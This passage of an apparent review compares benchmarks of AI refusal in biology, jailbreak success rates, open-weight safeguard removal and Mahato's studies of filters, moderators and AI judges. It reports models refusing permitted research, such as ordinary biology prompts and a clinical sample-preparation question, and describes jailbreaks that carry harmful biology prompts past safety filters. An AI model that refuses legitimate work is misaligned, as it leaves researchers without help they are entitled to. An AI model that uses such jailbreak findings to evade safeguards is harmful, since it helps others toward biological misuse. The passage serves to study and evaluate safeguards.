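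SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that over-refusal affects a minority of questions, mostly those close to the dangerous material. The results partly support this. Sonnet 4.6 consistently refused 33 Related Biology prompts. Of these, 23 were on the ten topics that the benchmark places close to the boundary, which is 38% of the prompts on those topics. But the model also refused 12% of the prompts about ordinary biology, including some on protein engineering and the structure of molecules, and that is a high rate for someone who uses an assistant every day.

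The Related Biology prompts may also be unusually easy to recognise as harmless. They tend to be shorter and more conceptual than the high-risk prompts, so a model could tell the two sets apart partly by style. Weidener and colleagues' matched prompts largely avoid this problem but cover far less of biology.

### Scores that change within weeks

A model's refusal rate can change while its name stays the same. On 2 July 2026, *BioTIER* retested four models that it had first tested in May, using the same prompts and grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the high-risk prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's fell from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8's rate stayed at about 95%.

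SecureBio attributes such changes to companies adjusting the safeguards around their models. The evidence for this is strong in Gemini's case, because the provider's filter produced none of its refusals in May and almost all of them in July. The change had little effect on legitimate users, since all four models' answer rates on Related Biology stayed within about two points. This suggests that a developer can make a system refuse more hazardous requests without refusing more harmless ones.

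Rankings based on older tests may already be wrong. Grok 4.20 had the best J in RefusalBench in May, but by July it was refusing noticeably fewer of the high-risk prompts in the other benchmark.

Kimi K2.6 also had very different refusal rates on the two benchmarks. It refused 91.5% of the benign protein-design prompts in RefusalBench, but fewer than 30% of the high-risk prompts in *BioTIER*, whose evaluators tested it in early June. The gap may come from the prompts, which differ greatly, or the two teams may have reached the model through services with different filters. The published rates aren't enough to determine which explanation is right. A buyer who read only one of the benchmarks would be badly mistaken about how often this model refuses.

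### When the wording does not reveal the hazard

In both benchmarks, the hazard is visible in the text of the request. A real project may involve files whose contents matter more than the request. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice a hazard that they can discover only by analysing biological data.

Fourteen experts wrote two sets of tasks. The 61 Routine tasks come from published research and often contain alarming words. One is a request for small proteins that bind to a named snake toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. The 46 Red-Team tasks are fictional and sound ordinary, but each has a hazard hidden in the attached data. One is a request for help producing a protein that is identified only in the attached file, so the agent has to examine the file to find out that the protein is toxic.

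The team tested 16 configurations, each a model plus the software that lets it use tools, and ran every task three times. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on Red-Team tasks. Nearly every configuration refused Routine tasks more often than Red-Team tasks, so its J was negative.

Wintermute and colleagues suggest that the systems reacted mostly to surface wording. Configurations that refused many Routine tasks also refused many Red-Team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The Routine tasks were full of terms such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", while the Red-Team tasks left out the obvious terms but still contained technical phrases that might trigger a filter. Most refusals also came from the providers' filters, before the agent had reasoned about the data.

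The correlation alone does not prove this explanation, because it could be just as high if some providers were more cautious about everything, even if each system could tell the two kinds of task apart. The negative J is better evidence, since a system that understood the biology should refuse the concealed hazards more often than the other tasks. A more decisive experiment would change only the wording, then only the data. The paper reports no such experiment.

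The design also made a negative result likely, because the experts deliberately made legitimate tasks sound suspicious and hazardous tasks sound innocent. The results therefore show how the safeguards handle misleading wording, but not how often they refuse ordinary biologists.

Wording helps explain why several models look selective in RefusalBench and most configurations look worse than random here. RefusalBench prompts name the target, and the dual-use example printed in the paper even labels it a select agent, so a filter that only looked for listed names could score very well. But Anthropic's safeguards apparently responded to the kind of task as well. When the target was a harmless human protein, the company's models refused 10.1% of requests to predict its structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. Weidener and colleagues concede, however, that they cannot rule out a keyword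 filter.

### Asking agents to judge the request

Wintermute and colleagues also asked agents to judge whether a task should go ahead, without performing it. An agent had to accept or refuse the task and select a reason from a fixed list. Refusing a Red-Team task counted as correct only if at least one of the agent's reasons matched a human reviewer's.

With this instruction, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the Red-Team tasks, compared with 13% when they were asked only to do the work. The paper takes this as a sign that reasoning can uncover hazards that filters miss, but calls the estimates preliminary because the filters blocked so many attempts. The largest increase is about three more correct refusals out of 46 tasks.

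The instruction to look for danger also raised GPT-5.5's own refusals of legitimate Routine tasks from 4% to 20%, in addition to the 40% that the provider's filter blocked either way. This 16-point rise in false alarms was more than twice the largest gain in detected hazards. On this evidence, asking for a judgement made at least one model more cautious without clearly making it better at telling dangerous requests from legitimate ones. Testers can measure how selective the filter and the model each are only if they record which of them refused.

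### Disagreement about what to refuse

The reliability of J depends on how the prompts are labelled. RefusalBench labels prompts "dual-use" based on the origin of the target protein, and J counts refusing them as the desired result. But a protein that binds to a toxin might neutralise it, and the dual-use example asks for a binder for a bacterial toxin as part of a research programme. Including a select agent in a prompt makes the subject sensitive but does not by itself make the request harmful. Pannu and colleagues raised a similar objection to tests built around lists of organisms.

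The snake-toxin task in BioSecBench-Refusal is much the same request, yet that benchmark classes it as Routine. A model that refused both requests would gain credit for selectivity in one benchmark and lose it in the other. Wintermute and colleagues do not call their Routine tasks "perfectly safe", but they argue that refusing them sets a stricter standard than scientific journals do, since the methods are already published. That comparison is reasonable for the information itself, but an agent that carries out the analysis gives a user more than a published paper does.

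Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 control prompts that any careful model should refuse. They are open requests for help in making something more harmful, with no mention of a defensive or medical purpose. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused them only 1.3% of the time, which is hard to defend under any view of dual-use research.

Using the control prompts as the hazardous group changes the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 96.0% of them, which raises its J from 0.132 to 0.922, while GPT-5.4 Mini's J falls from 0.379 to 0.064. Weidener and colleagues prefer the original calculation because distinguishing between matched prompts is harder and, in their view, more relevant to biosecurity. But if most of the dual-use prompts are legitimate research, engaging with them, as Gemini does, may be appropriate. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that only independent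 experts could separate justified refusals from over-refusals in the borderline group. The same is true of the dual-use group.

The labels in *BioTIER* are more defensible because experts examined what each prompt requested and had to agree. The right answer can also depend on the user, as its middle set shows. A model that refused both high-risk sets and answered all of Related Biology would score perfectly for the general public, but it would wrongly refuse 149 of the 293 prompts (51%) permitted for a verified scientist, who should have access to the middle set.

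### The costs of caution and permissiveness

Researchers who favour caution near the boundary argue that a dangerous request can look like ordinary science. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. The cases do not establish that any of the scientists intended misuse, but they suggest that a request can be unsafe even when it is professionally worded and comes from a trained scientist.

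A model may also give more information than the user requested. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), Stanford microbiologist David Relman told the New York Times that a chatbot had answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask it". If an innocuous question can lead to such material, a provider has some reason to stop the conversation early. The companies replied that the outputs reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. Other scientists in the same report warned that tighter limits could hold back medical research.

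Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports a case of over-refusal in which Claude's restrictions interfered with work by researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. OpenAI executives were reluctant to have their models refuse many biology questions, because health workers and drug researchers rely on them.

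The problem persists in newer models than those in the three benchmarks. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, September 2026), a researcher's blog post, describes a question about a method for preparing clinical samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, all answered. A molecular biologist gave the best open-weight answers 85% and Opus 5's answer 75%. This was one question with one grader, but it illustrates how over-refusal is likely to move honest users to models with weaker safeguards. Malicious users can also switch models, and *BioTIER* also examined what several models would collectively answer.

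Refusals do more damage when an agent has to complete a series of steps, because one refusal can end the project. If each of ten steps had an independent 2% chance of refusal, about 18% of projects would stop before the end. An over-refusal rate that seems negligible in a chatbot could make an automated laboratory assistant unreliable.

Some of the strongest criticism of over-refusal comes from people with a commercial interest in more permissive models. Several of Wintermute's co-authors work at LatchBio, which runs a platform for testing biology agents, or at American Wetware, its partner on the benchmark. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, a co-author of the paper, describing his daily experience with frontier AI as "one of frustration". Weidener and colleagues work at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence and treat refusals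 largely as an obstacle to automated protein design. SecureBio approaches the subject from biosecurity. Several AI companies helped fund its benchmark, but it states that funders had no influence on the prompts, methods or analysis. These interests matter most in the labelling, where each team had to decide which refusals to count as mistakes.

Different rules for different users would settle part of the dispute. Wintermute and colleagues argue that an open consumer assistant should not have to meet the same standard as a platform for verified life scientists, and the middle set in *BioTIER* is based on the same idea. But an identity check can confirm where someone works without showing what they intend to do, and the users in Anthropic's five cases were scientists.

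## Jailbreak success and unprotected models

Refusal tests record how a model responds to a plain request. Someone whose request is refused can try a jailbreak, an input written to get past the model's safeguards. Companies measure the jailbreak success rate through red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker.

### What the percentage depends on

The same model can have different jailbreak success rates in different tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the rate also depends on the testers' procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling.

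Suppose testers send a model 100 hazardous requests. It answers 20 without a jailbreak, and jailbreaks get it to answer 8 of the other 80. The success rate is 8% of all requests or 10% of those the model first refused, and it rises to 28% if the testers also count the first 20 answers. They could lower all three figures by choosing requests so obviously hazardous that any filter would catch them.

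The attackers' skill can matter even more. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks against the filter that protects three of the company's models, using 25 harmful biology prompts. The strongest jailbreak got 92% to 100% of the prompts past the filter, depending on the model. A few others got more than half through, and the rest got almost none through. An average over all 28 would look reassuring, but an attacker with the strongest one would nearly always get a prompt past the filter.

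Time matters because a patient attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each jailbreak attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. One company might report the 1%, while another counts a request as broken if any of 100 attempts works and reports 63% for an equally secure system. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many claims about which system is safer rest on comparing figures that measure different things, as in this example, or on measurements with low validity.

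Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from failures, and a jailbreak that has worked once will often work again. But they gain nothing by repeating an attempt that a filter reliably blocks, and the provider may suspend their account. In each of the hypothetical cases below, the first attempt at a randomly chosen request has a 1% chance of success.

| What happens when the attacker keeps trying | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
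|---|---|
| Every attempt has an independent 1% chance | 63% |
| One request in 100 always works and the others never do | 1% |
| The chance is 1% for 50 attempts, then 5% because the attacker has learned | 95% |

A tester who tries each request only once would record a rate of about 1% in all three cases.

The measured success rate also depends on the scoring rule. A judge that flags borderline answers will record a higher rate than one that flags only complete answers. Zhu and colleagues counted a prompt as getting through if the filter did not block the exchange, so an exchange could count as a success for the attacker even if the model itself refused.

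### Forbidden content and useful help

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) observes that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears. They therefore don't test whether the content is correct or whether a user could act on it. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) examined transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models frequently gave novices incorrect advice. A test that scores only whether the model answered would give that advice the same score as correct advice.

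A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured this loss using models set up to refuse harmless questions with easily checked answers, in subjects such as biology and mathematics. Researchers could then measure a jailbroken model's accuracy without asking it for anything dangerous. They found that many jailbreaks reduced accuracy, and they called this loss the jailbreak tax. If the loss were always large, it would give developers some reassurance, because an attacker who got past the safeguards would be left with a weaker assistant.

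Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduce capability less in more capable models. They ran their 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice questions, including WMDP-Bio and the text questions from VCT. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a persistent attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length, and 2% under the strongest jailbreak. They therefore recommend that safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy, should not rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable.

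That advice seems right for answering questions, but there is less evidence that it holds for longer work. Across the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on WMDP-Bio, which mostly tests recall. An agent also has to get many steps right, whereas a multiple-choice question requires only one correct selection. In a preliminary test on an agent task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost an average of 40% under some of the jailbreaks. This loss may still offer some protection against the misuse of agents, but relying on it for the next model would be risky.

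Vaccaro and colleagues also note that red-team reports rarely compare the model with conventional tools such as web search. A jailbreak that extracts a paragraph from a standard textbook therefore counts as much as one that extracts something no search would find. Testers could give a second group the same requests and number of hours, along with a search engine, then have specialists mark both sets of answers without knowing their source. This kind of comparison could check AI companies' claim that the chatbot answers shown to the New York Times reflected public information.

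### Choosing a more permissive model

A jailbreak test covers only one of the many models a user can choose from. *BioTIER* examined what someone could obtain by giving its 398 high-risk prompts to several models without a jailbreak. It counted a model as refusing a prompt if the model refused in at least seven of ten runs.

The most permissive of the 52 models answered 379 of the prompts, or 95.2%. Adding a second model raised the share answered by at least one model to 96.5%, and six models together reached 97.5%. The other 46 added nothing, because every model refused the last ten prompts. The gains were small because more cautious models refused most of the prompts that permissive ones refused, along with many others.

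On these figures, an attacker hardly needs to combine models, since a single permissive one is enough. Someone who used only the four leading closed models that the evaluators retested in July would have received answers to about 60% of the prompts, none of them from the strictest model. If only those four models were available, their safeguards would make a substantial difference.

The 95.2% figure is an upper limit on access to correct information, because the graders did not check answers for accuracy. A weak model that answers every question may answer many of them badly. *BioTIER* also notes that open-weight models, which are over-represented among the permissive models, are still less capable than the best closed models. The better a permissive model's answers are, the more it undermines the safeguards on a strict one.

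### Models whose safeguards users can remove

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the provider's filters and train it further. In an interview published by RAND, Steph Guerra described a 2026 study in which her team tested several of these models for biosecurity risks. The team found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. It also found that removing the open-weight models' safeguards was cheap and easy enough for many capable actors to do.

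Someone who can remove a model's safeguards has little need for a jailbreak. However, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point cautions that removing refusals from the largest models is an uncertain process and can in many cases degrade their performance. Evaluators therefore need to test the modified model's biology skills as well as whether it still refuses.

Other evidence suggests that open models are not far behind. According to Zhang, OpenAI found in August 2025 that its larger open-weight model scored 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put closed models less than a year ahead on prominent AI benchmarks. If that holds for the biology that matters to an attacker, safeguards on a closed model may keep a new ability out of reach only for months.

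A delay of months can still be valuable. Jailbreaking a closed model gives an attacker little if an unprotected model can do the same work. It matters much more when the closed model can do something no open model can, which is most likely just after its release. A developer could make its jailbreak results more useful by stating which of the model's dangerous abilities are unavailable elsewhere.

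Open-weight models need a different test. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends assessing what a well-resourced actor could get a model to do with further training, rather than what the model does as released. It also recommends setting the danger threshold at a lower level of released capability for open-weight models than for closed ones. Few developers seem to test with these risks in mind. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four evaluation approaches they propose, and most met none.

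Guerra would like safeguards that survive tampering, but she is unsure whether anyone will achieve them. She also describes getting information out of a model as one small step on the long path to an attack.

### What a jailbreak test can establish

When testers reproduce a successful jailbreak, they show that the model can produce the content and that its safeguards at the time did not stop it. The developer then knows what to fix, and can check whether the fix worked against that attack by repeating the test with the same requests, attackers, time limit and scoring rule.

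Failed jailbreak attempts give weaker assurance, though the assurance grows with the number of attempts. Kaur calculates that testers need 299 independent attempts without a success to rule out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence. If 200 attempts all fail, the true rate could still be 1%, and at that rate an attacker making 100 independent attempts would more likely than not succeed at least once.

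Rarer failures are much harder to rule out. If an evaluator thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.05%, then 520 prompts without a harmful answer should lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%. Kaur applied this kind of calculation to eight existing test suites and found them adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

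Better attacks help more than extra prompts if they distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails, it provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in a test for the 0.1% harm rate. A campaign that succeeds against 90% of both provides no evidence either way.

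Reports would be more informative if, for each successful jailbreak, they also gave the attackers' skills, the hours and attempts they spent, and any special access they had. Specialists should check whether the answers are correct. Testers should also use harmless questions of similar difficulty to measure how much performance the model loses under the same jailbreak.

These additions can reverse a ranking. Suppose an attempt on model A takes five minutes and succeeds 2% of the time, and 80% of the answers obtained are correct. An attempt on model B takes two hours and succeeds 20% of the time, but only 25% of the answers are correct. In 100 hours, an attacker would expect:

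Model A: 1,200 attempts × 0.02 × 0.80 ≈ 19 correct answers

Model B: 50 attempts × 0.20 × 0.25 = 2.5 correct answers

Model B's jailbreak success rate is ten times model A's, yet the attacker gets nearly eight times as many correct answers from model A. Some attackers may need only one correct answer, so testers should also report how long it took to get the first.

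## Which safeguard acted and what the answer still contains

Refusal and jailbreak tests usually label each request as refused or answered. This label does not show whether a refusal came from the provider's filter, the model, or a separate program that read the model's draft and withheld it. It also does not show what a partial answer still contains.

In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) tried to measure which safeguard acted in biology assistants and what their answers still contained. This single-author preprint from New York University first appeared in July 2026, and its six studies provide most of the evidence on these two questions. The "uplift" in its title is a change in what a system delivers on benchmark questions. Mahato did not test whether the answers let anyone accomplish more.

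### Dividing the credit between safeguards

The access path in these studies has two stages. First, the provider either refuses the request or returns a draft answer. The draft then goes to a controller, a separate program that a developer can add after the model. The controller allows the draft, attaches a warning, redacts part of it or refuses. Warnings, redactions and refusals all count as interventions.

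If P is the share of requests that the provider blocks, and D is the share of the remaining requests on which the controller intervenes, then the total intervention rate is:

I = P + (1 − P)D

The controller never sees a request that the provider has blocked, which is why D applies only to the remaining 1 − P. With capital letters for hazardous requests and small letters for benign ones, selectivity divides into a provider part and a controller part:

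S = (P − p) + ((1 − P)D − (1 − p)d)

Here is an invented example with 100 requests of each kind:

| | Hazardous | Benign | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider blocks | 60 | 30 | +30 |
| Controller blocks afterwards | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Total blocked | 70 | 50 | +20 |

The provider's filter alone achieved a selectivity of 30 points, and adding the controller lowered it to 20. A tester who sees only the totals will record the 20 points and may wrongly credit the controller with some of them. The developer might still keep the controller because it stops ten more hazardous requests, but for each of those it also refuses two requests from honest users.

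The −10 measures what this controller adds behind this filter, not how well the controller would work on its own. The controller received only the 40 hazardous requests that the filter had missed, which were probably the hardest to recognise, and it might also have caught most of the other 60. A developer who moves to another provider has to measure the figure again.

To tell which safeguard acted, testers need to record more than the visible text. In Mahato's studies, a provider refusal arrived as an empty reply with a code that gave the reason. The first version of the collection software read only the text and missed the code, so Mahato had to discard the first few responses and start again. Some benchmarks offer indirect evidence instead. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models fell under a single reason, safety policy. They think this points to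 a few standard templates in the access path rather than case-by-case decisions by the model.

The scheme still doesn't identify refusals that the model writes in ordinary sentences. The controller receives them as drafts like any other, so they don't count as provider refusals. Testers who want to know whether the provider, the model or the controller acted would also have to classify the drafts.

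### The provider floor

A developer may want to cap the share of legitimate requests that its safeguards obstruct. Mahato used a cap of 20%. The total for benign requests, p + (1 − p)d, can never be lower than p, so a cap below p is out of reach. If the provider blocks 30% of benign requests, the total is still 30% when the controller never intervenes, because the controller has no draft to restore. Mahato calls this minimum the provider floor. A developer whose provider floor is above the cap cannot solve the problem by adjusting the controller, but can change provider, ask for an arrangement with fewer restrictions for vetted users, or accept a higher cap.

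When the floor p is below the cap L, the controller may intervene on at most (L − p)/(1 − p) of the benign requests that reach it. With a cap of 20% and a floor of 10%, that is about 11%.

In practice, these floors can be high. In the first study, Mahato ran 562 public benchmark questions through four models and six controllers. On a set of legitimate questions designed to detect over-refusal, providers blocked 33.1% of those sent to Claude Opus 4.8 and 32.0% of those sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6, but none sent to Gemini 3.5 Flash or OpenAI's o4-mini. So no controller could have met the 20% cap with either Claude model.

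The controllers had room to make a difference on the two models without a floor, Gemini and o4-mini. The best controller was a moderator, a second language model that reads the draft and chooses an action. With a Claude model in this role, selectivity was 59.6 points on Gemini's drafts and 27.7 on o4-mini's, and the system intervened on at most 3.3% of the legitimate questions held back for testing. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear because Mahato settled on the analysis after seeing the data. Making the comparison uniform across all the controllers lowered the o4-mini figure from 57.4 points to 27.7.

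The results also depend heavily on which model moderates. When a Gemini model moderated the same saved drafts, selectivity was 2.5 points on Gemini's drafts and 36.1 on o4-mini's. The Gemini moderator allowed 508 responses on which the Claude moderator had intervened. A ready-made toxicity filter from IBM had no selectivity on either model's drafts, though it could not process most of the longer ones in full.

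Controllers that relied on simple rules about wording and layout mostly reacted to the form of an answer. One that examined only the output intervened on 97.7% of the legitimate questions. Another combined rules for the request and the output. It checked for numbered steps, which most people use to write a protocol whatever its purpose, and removing that check changed 37.3% of its decisions.

### Two passes from one filter

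Mahato fixed the models, controllers and pass criteria before the second study and had an outside service timestamp the plan. That matters because someone who tries many combinations and chooses the criteria afterwards will nearly always find a combination that passes.

The study paired Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with three controllers each. Each controller scored its decisions from 0 to 1, and the researchers searched for the lowest threshold at which the system stayed within the 20% cap on ordinary research questions from LAB-Bench. If no threshold worked, they classed the configuration as "infeasible". To pass, a configuration also needed positive selectivity on the 47 matched pairs of benign and dual-use prompts from RefusalBench.

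Both tests used confidence bounds instead of the observed rates, since a low rate on about a hundred questions may be due to chance. With a Gemini moderator behind Opus, for example, the system intervened on 3.7% of the held-out research questions, but the upper bound calculated from the questions used to set the threshold was 14.3%.

Mahato had decided that two passes out of six would confirm that selective configurations exist, and exactly two passed. The table leaves out the two configurations with a Claude moderator, which were infeasible.

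| Model | Controller | Total selectivity | Provider part | Controller part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini moderator | +51.1 | +55.3 | −4.3 | Passed |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Wording and layout rules | +55.3 | +55.3 | 0.0 | Passed |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini moderator | +6.4 | 0.0 | +6.4 | Failed |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Wording and layout rules | +2.1 | 0.0 | +2.1 | Failed |

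Both controllers passed because of the provider's filter, although the final labels alone would suggest that the controllers themselves worked. The provider refused all 47 dual-use prompts sent to Opus and 21 of the 47 benign ones, which accounts for the whole 55.3-point difference between the two refusal rates. The rules added no interventions. The Gemini moderator obstructed two more benign prompts, both because its output did not fit the required format, which the plan counted as an intervention.

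The results also don't show that the controllers are useless. No dual-use prompt to Opus reached them, so their contribution there could only be zero or negative. On the Gemini path, all 47 prompts reached the controllers, which added 6.4 and 2.1 points. Those gains have lower bounds of −12.8 and −17.0, so they could easily be due to chance.

The Claude moderator failed mainly because its output was malformed for 62.1% of the Opus drafts it received and 71.5% of the Gemini drafts. When a live system cannot read the moderator's decision, blocking the answer obstructs honest users, and delivering it may let hazardous material through. Mahato scored each failure in whichever way was worse for the configuration. This scoring is harsh, but a moderator that fails this often is not a working safeguard, even if its judgement is sound.

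### When selectivity is not enough

The two passing configurations stayed within the 20% cap on ordinary research questions, but they intervened on 23 and 21 of RefusalBench's 47 benign protein-design prompts (49% and 45%). The burden on a developer whose customers design proteins would therefore be well above 20%.

Mahato's third study therefore applied the cap to the benign half of the matched pairs. It tested the two passing configurations, unchanged, on 104 new pairs from BioCalibrate, a set of biology questions labeled for whether a model should refuse. Selectivity stayed clearly positive, at 48.1 points with the Gemini moderator and 61.5 with the rules. But the upper bounds on benign intervention were 51.8% and 40.9% respectively, so both configurations failed.

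Neither could realistically have passed, because the provider had already refused 31 of the 104 benign requests (29.8%) and 92 of the hazardous ones. This time the rules raised selectivity slightly, by 2.9 points. The Gemini moderator lowered it by 10.6 points, again because of malformed outputs.

The 104 pairs are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. BioCalibrate was built from 30 handwritten seed questions. A model then generated variants, which were validated automatically. Many of the pairs may therefore be very similar, but the usual confidence bounds treat them as independent. Mahato could not trace which pairs came from the same seed. The labels are also not expert judgements, so some of the refusals counted as wrong may be defensible.

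A fourth study was meant to repeat the test on a model from another provider. The hosting service reported that the chosen model did not exist, and the plan ruled out a substitute, so the study produced no data. As a result, every strong provider effect in the paper comes from Anthropic's access path.

### What a warning or redaction leaves behind

Warnings, redactions and refusals have all counted as interventions so far, but they affect the answer very differently. A warning leaves the whole answer in place, while a redaction removes part of it. The value of a redaction depends on whether the user was missing the information it removed.

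The student whose bacteria have stopped producing a detergent enzyme needs the likely cause and the control experiment from the assistant's reply, because her own protocol already lists the quantities. She would still have the help she needed if a controller deleted the quantities, but would lose nearly all of it if the controller deleted the diagnosis and left the quantities. An action log would record "redacted" in both cases. The same would be true if her project were dangerous.

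To find out what a safeguard removed, evaluators have to compare the draft with the delivered answer. This is slow to do by hand for thousands of answers, so they would like to use an AI judge. Mahato first tested whether such judges can detect a change whose direction is already known.

For the test, Mahato edited existing answers by adding or deleting material related to one of six kinds of practical detail: ordered steps, exact settings, ways to improve a result, troubleshooting, where to obtain materials, and readiness to begin. The inserted text deliberately contained no usable information. One sentence, for instance, tells the reader to set an unnamed setting to an unnamed value. Because the two versions of each answer differ only by the edit, it is known which one contains more of that kind of detail, without anyone having to write real hazardous text.

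Other edits damaged a useful answer, for example by adding a contradiction or replacing the right answer with a wrong one, to test whether the judges detected the damage. Some edits changed only the formatting, which should have made no difference, and others hid instructions to the judge in the text. Each comparison ran twice, with the order of the two answers reversed the second time.

### Why no judge qualified

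An initial audit of 5,040 judgments failed and exposed an ambiguity in the scoring software. Mahato corrected the software and collected 7,200 new judgments on different answers from three models: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and o4-mini. Each judge gave numerical scores on all the criteria at once. The table shows four of the requirements and the minimum or maximum Mahato set in advance for each.

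| Judge | Valid output (at least 98%) | Correct direction (at least 90%) | Worst single criterion (at least 80%) | Verdict changed with order (at most 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.0% | 59.4% | 21.8% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.6% | 36.1% | 0.0% | 14.2% |
| o4-mini | 82.1% | 40.6% | 10.3% | 13.4% |

Two judges from different companies had to qualify before the study could make any claim about content, and no judge came close to qualifying. Mahato therefore reported no estimate for any of the 120 real comparisons in the sample between a draft and the answer delivered.

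The judges rarely ranked the two versions in the wrong order. In the initial audit, they mostly gave both versions the same score when practical detail had changed. Gemini did this 92.3% of the time, o4-mini 72.6% and Claude 50.6%. They were much better at detecting damage to a useful answer, judging about 80% of cases correctly. A judge that misses changes in practical detail could report that a redaction had removed nothing when it had removed the detail that mattered.

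Leaving the score unchanged is arguably right, because the wording of the edits names no setting or value and so is of no practical use to a reader. Mahato concedes that treating the placeholders as real detail is a limitation. The test shows that the judges failed to register a known change in the text, but not how they would handle a redaction that removed real information.

Combining the three judges did not solve the problem. In the initial audit, a majority vote was right 96.3% of the time when there was a usable majority, but only 71.4% of the time when the 93 pairs without one were counted as failures. The pairs on which judges disagree or give no valid verdict may well be the ones an evaluator most needs to settle.

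### Asking about one criterion at a time

In the same study, Mahato tried two simpler ways of asking about practical detail. When the model only had to judge whether one answer contained more, less or the same amount of one named type of detail, it matched the expected result 79.0% to 93.1% of the time, depending on the model. When it had to find the changed passage first, the range was 87.9% to 97.5%. The judges could evidently detect most of the edits, but their scores on a long form did not reflect them.

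These simpler formats changed several things at once, so Mahato's sixth study separated them. It took 240 fresh edits and had the same three judges assess each in six formats and both orders, for 8,640 judgments. Four of the formats give this comparison:

| | Numerical scores | More, less or the same |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria together | 53.3% | 57.6% |
| One criterion at a time | 55.7% | 71.7% |

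Asking the judges about one criterion at a time gained only about 2 points when they gave numerical scores, but about 14 when they chose between "more", "less" and "the same". Combining single-criterion questions with this three-way choice worked much better than using either alone.

The remaining two formats also required the judge to quote the changed passage, and accuracy fell to 40.9% and 42.5%. The drop from the earlier success with locating edits was largely due to the reply format, which had more fields and gave the judges no second chance to repair a malformed reply. Claude produced almost no valid output in these formats, while o4-mini was right 84.8% and 87.7% of the time. More than 94% of the usable replies were correct, but they covered less than half of the judgments.

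The best of the six formats reached 71.7%, well below the 90% that Mahato had required for qualification. The final study also had no unchanged pairs, so a judge that tends to report a difference whenever it is asked for one would not have lost score. In real use, such a judge would credit safeguards for redactions that changed nothing important. The one-criterion format should be tested on unchanged answers and on changes unrelated to the question before anyone relies on it.

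### Expert graders

People with the relevant training can instead judge whether real information would help someone. In an earlier pilot version of Mahato's work, seventeen graders with backgrounds in biosafety, AI safety or both rated answers without knowing which model or safeguard had produced them. They used separate five-point scales for how correct and helpful an answer was and for how much practical help it gave towards harm. The harmful requests were abstract stand-ins for real ones.

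The table gives their average ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Safeguard | Correctness on benign requests | Practical help on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None added | 0.964 | 0.225 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Safety instructions in the prompt | 0.993 | 0.005 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Separate controller | 0.863 | 0.089 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | None added | 0.969 | 0.335 |
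| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Safety instructions in the prompt | 0.990 | 0.245 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Separate controller | 0.801 | 0.195 |

For Claude, a few lines of instructions did better than the controller on both measures. For Gemini, the controller removed more of the harmful help but also damaged more of the honest answers. In some cases it kept so much of the draft's structure that the result was more useful to an attacker than a plain refusal. Counting interventions would not have revealed any of these effects.

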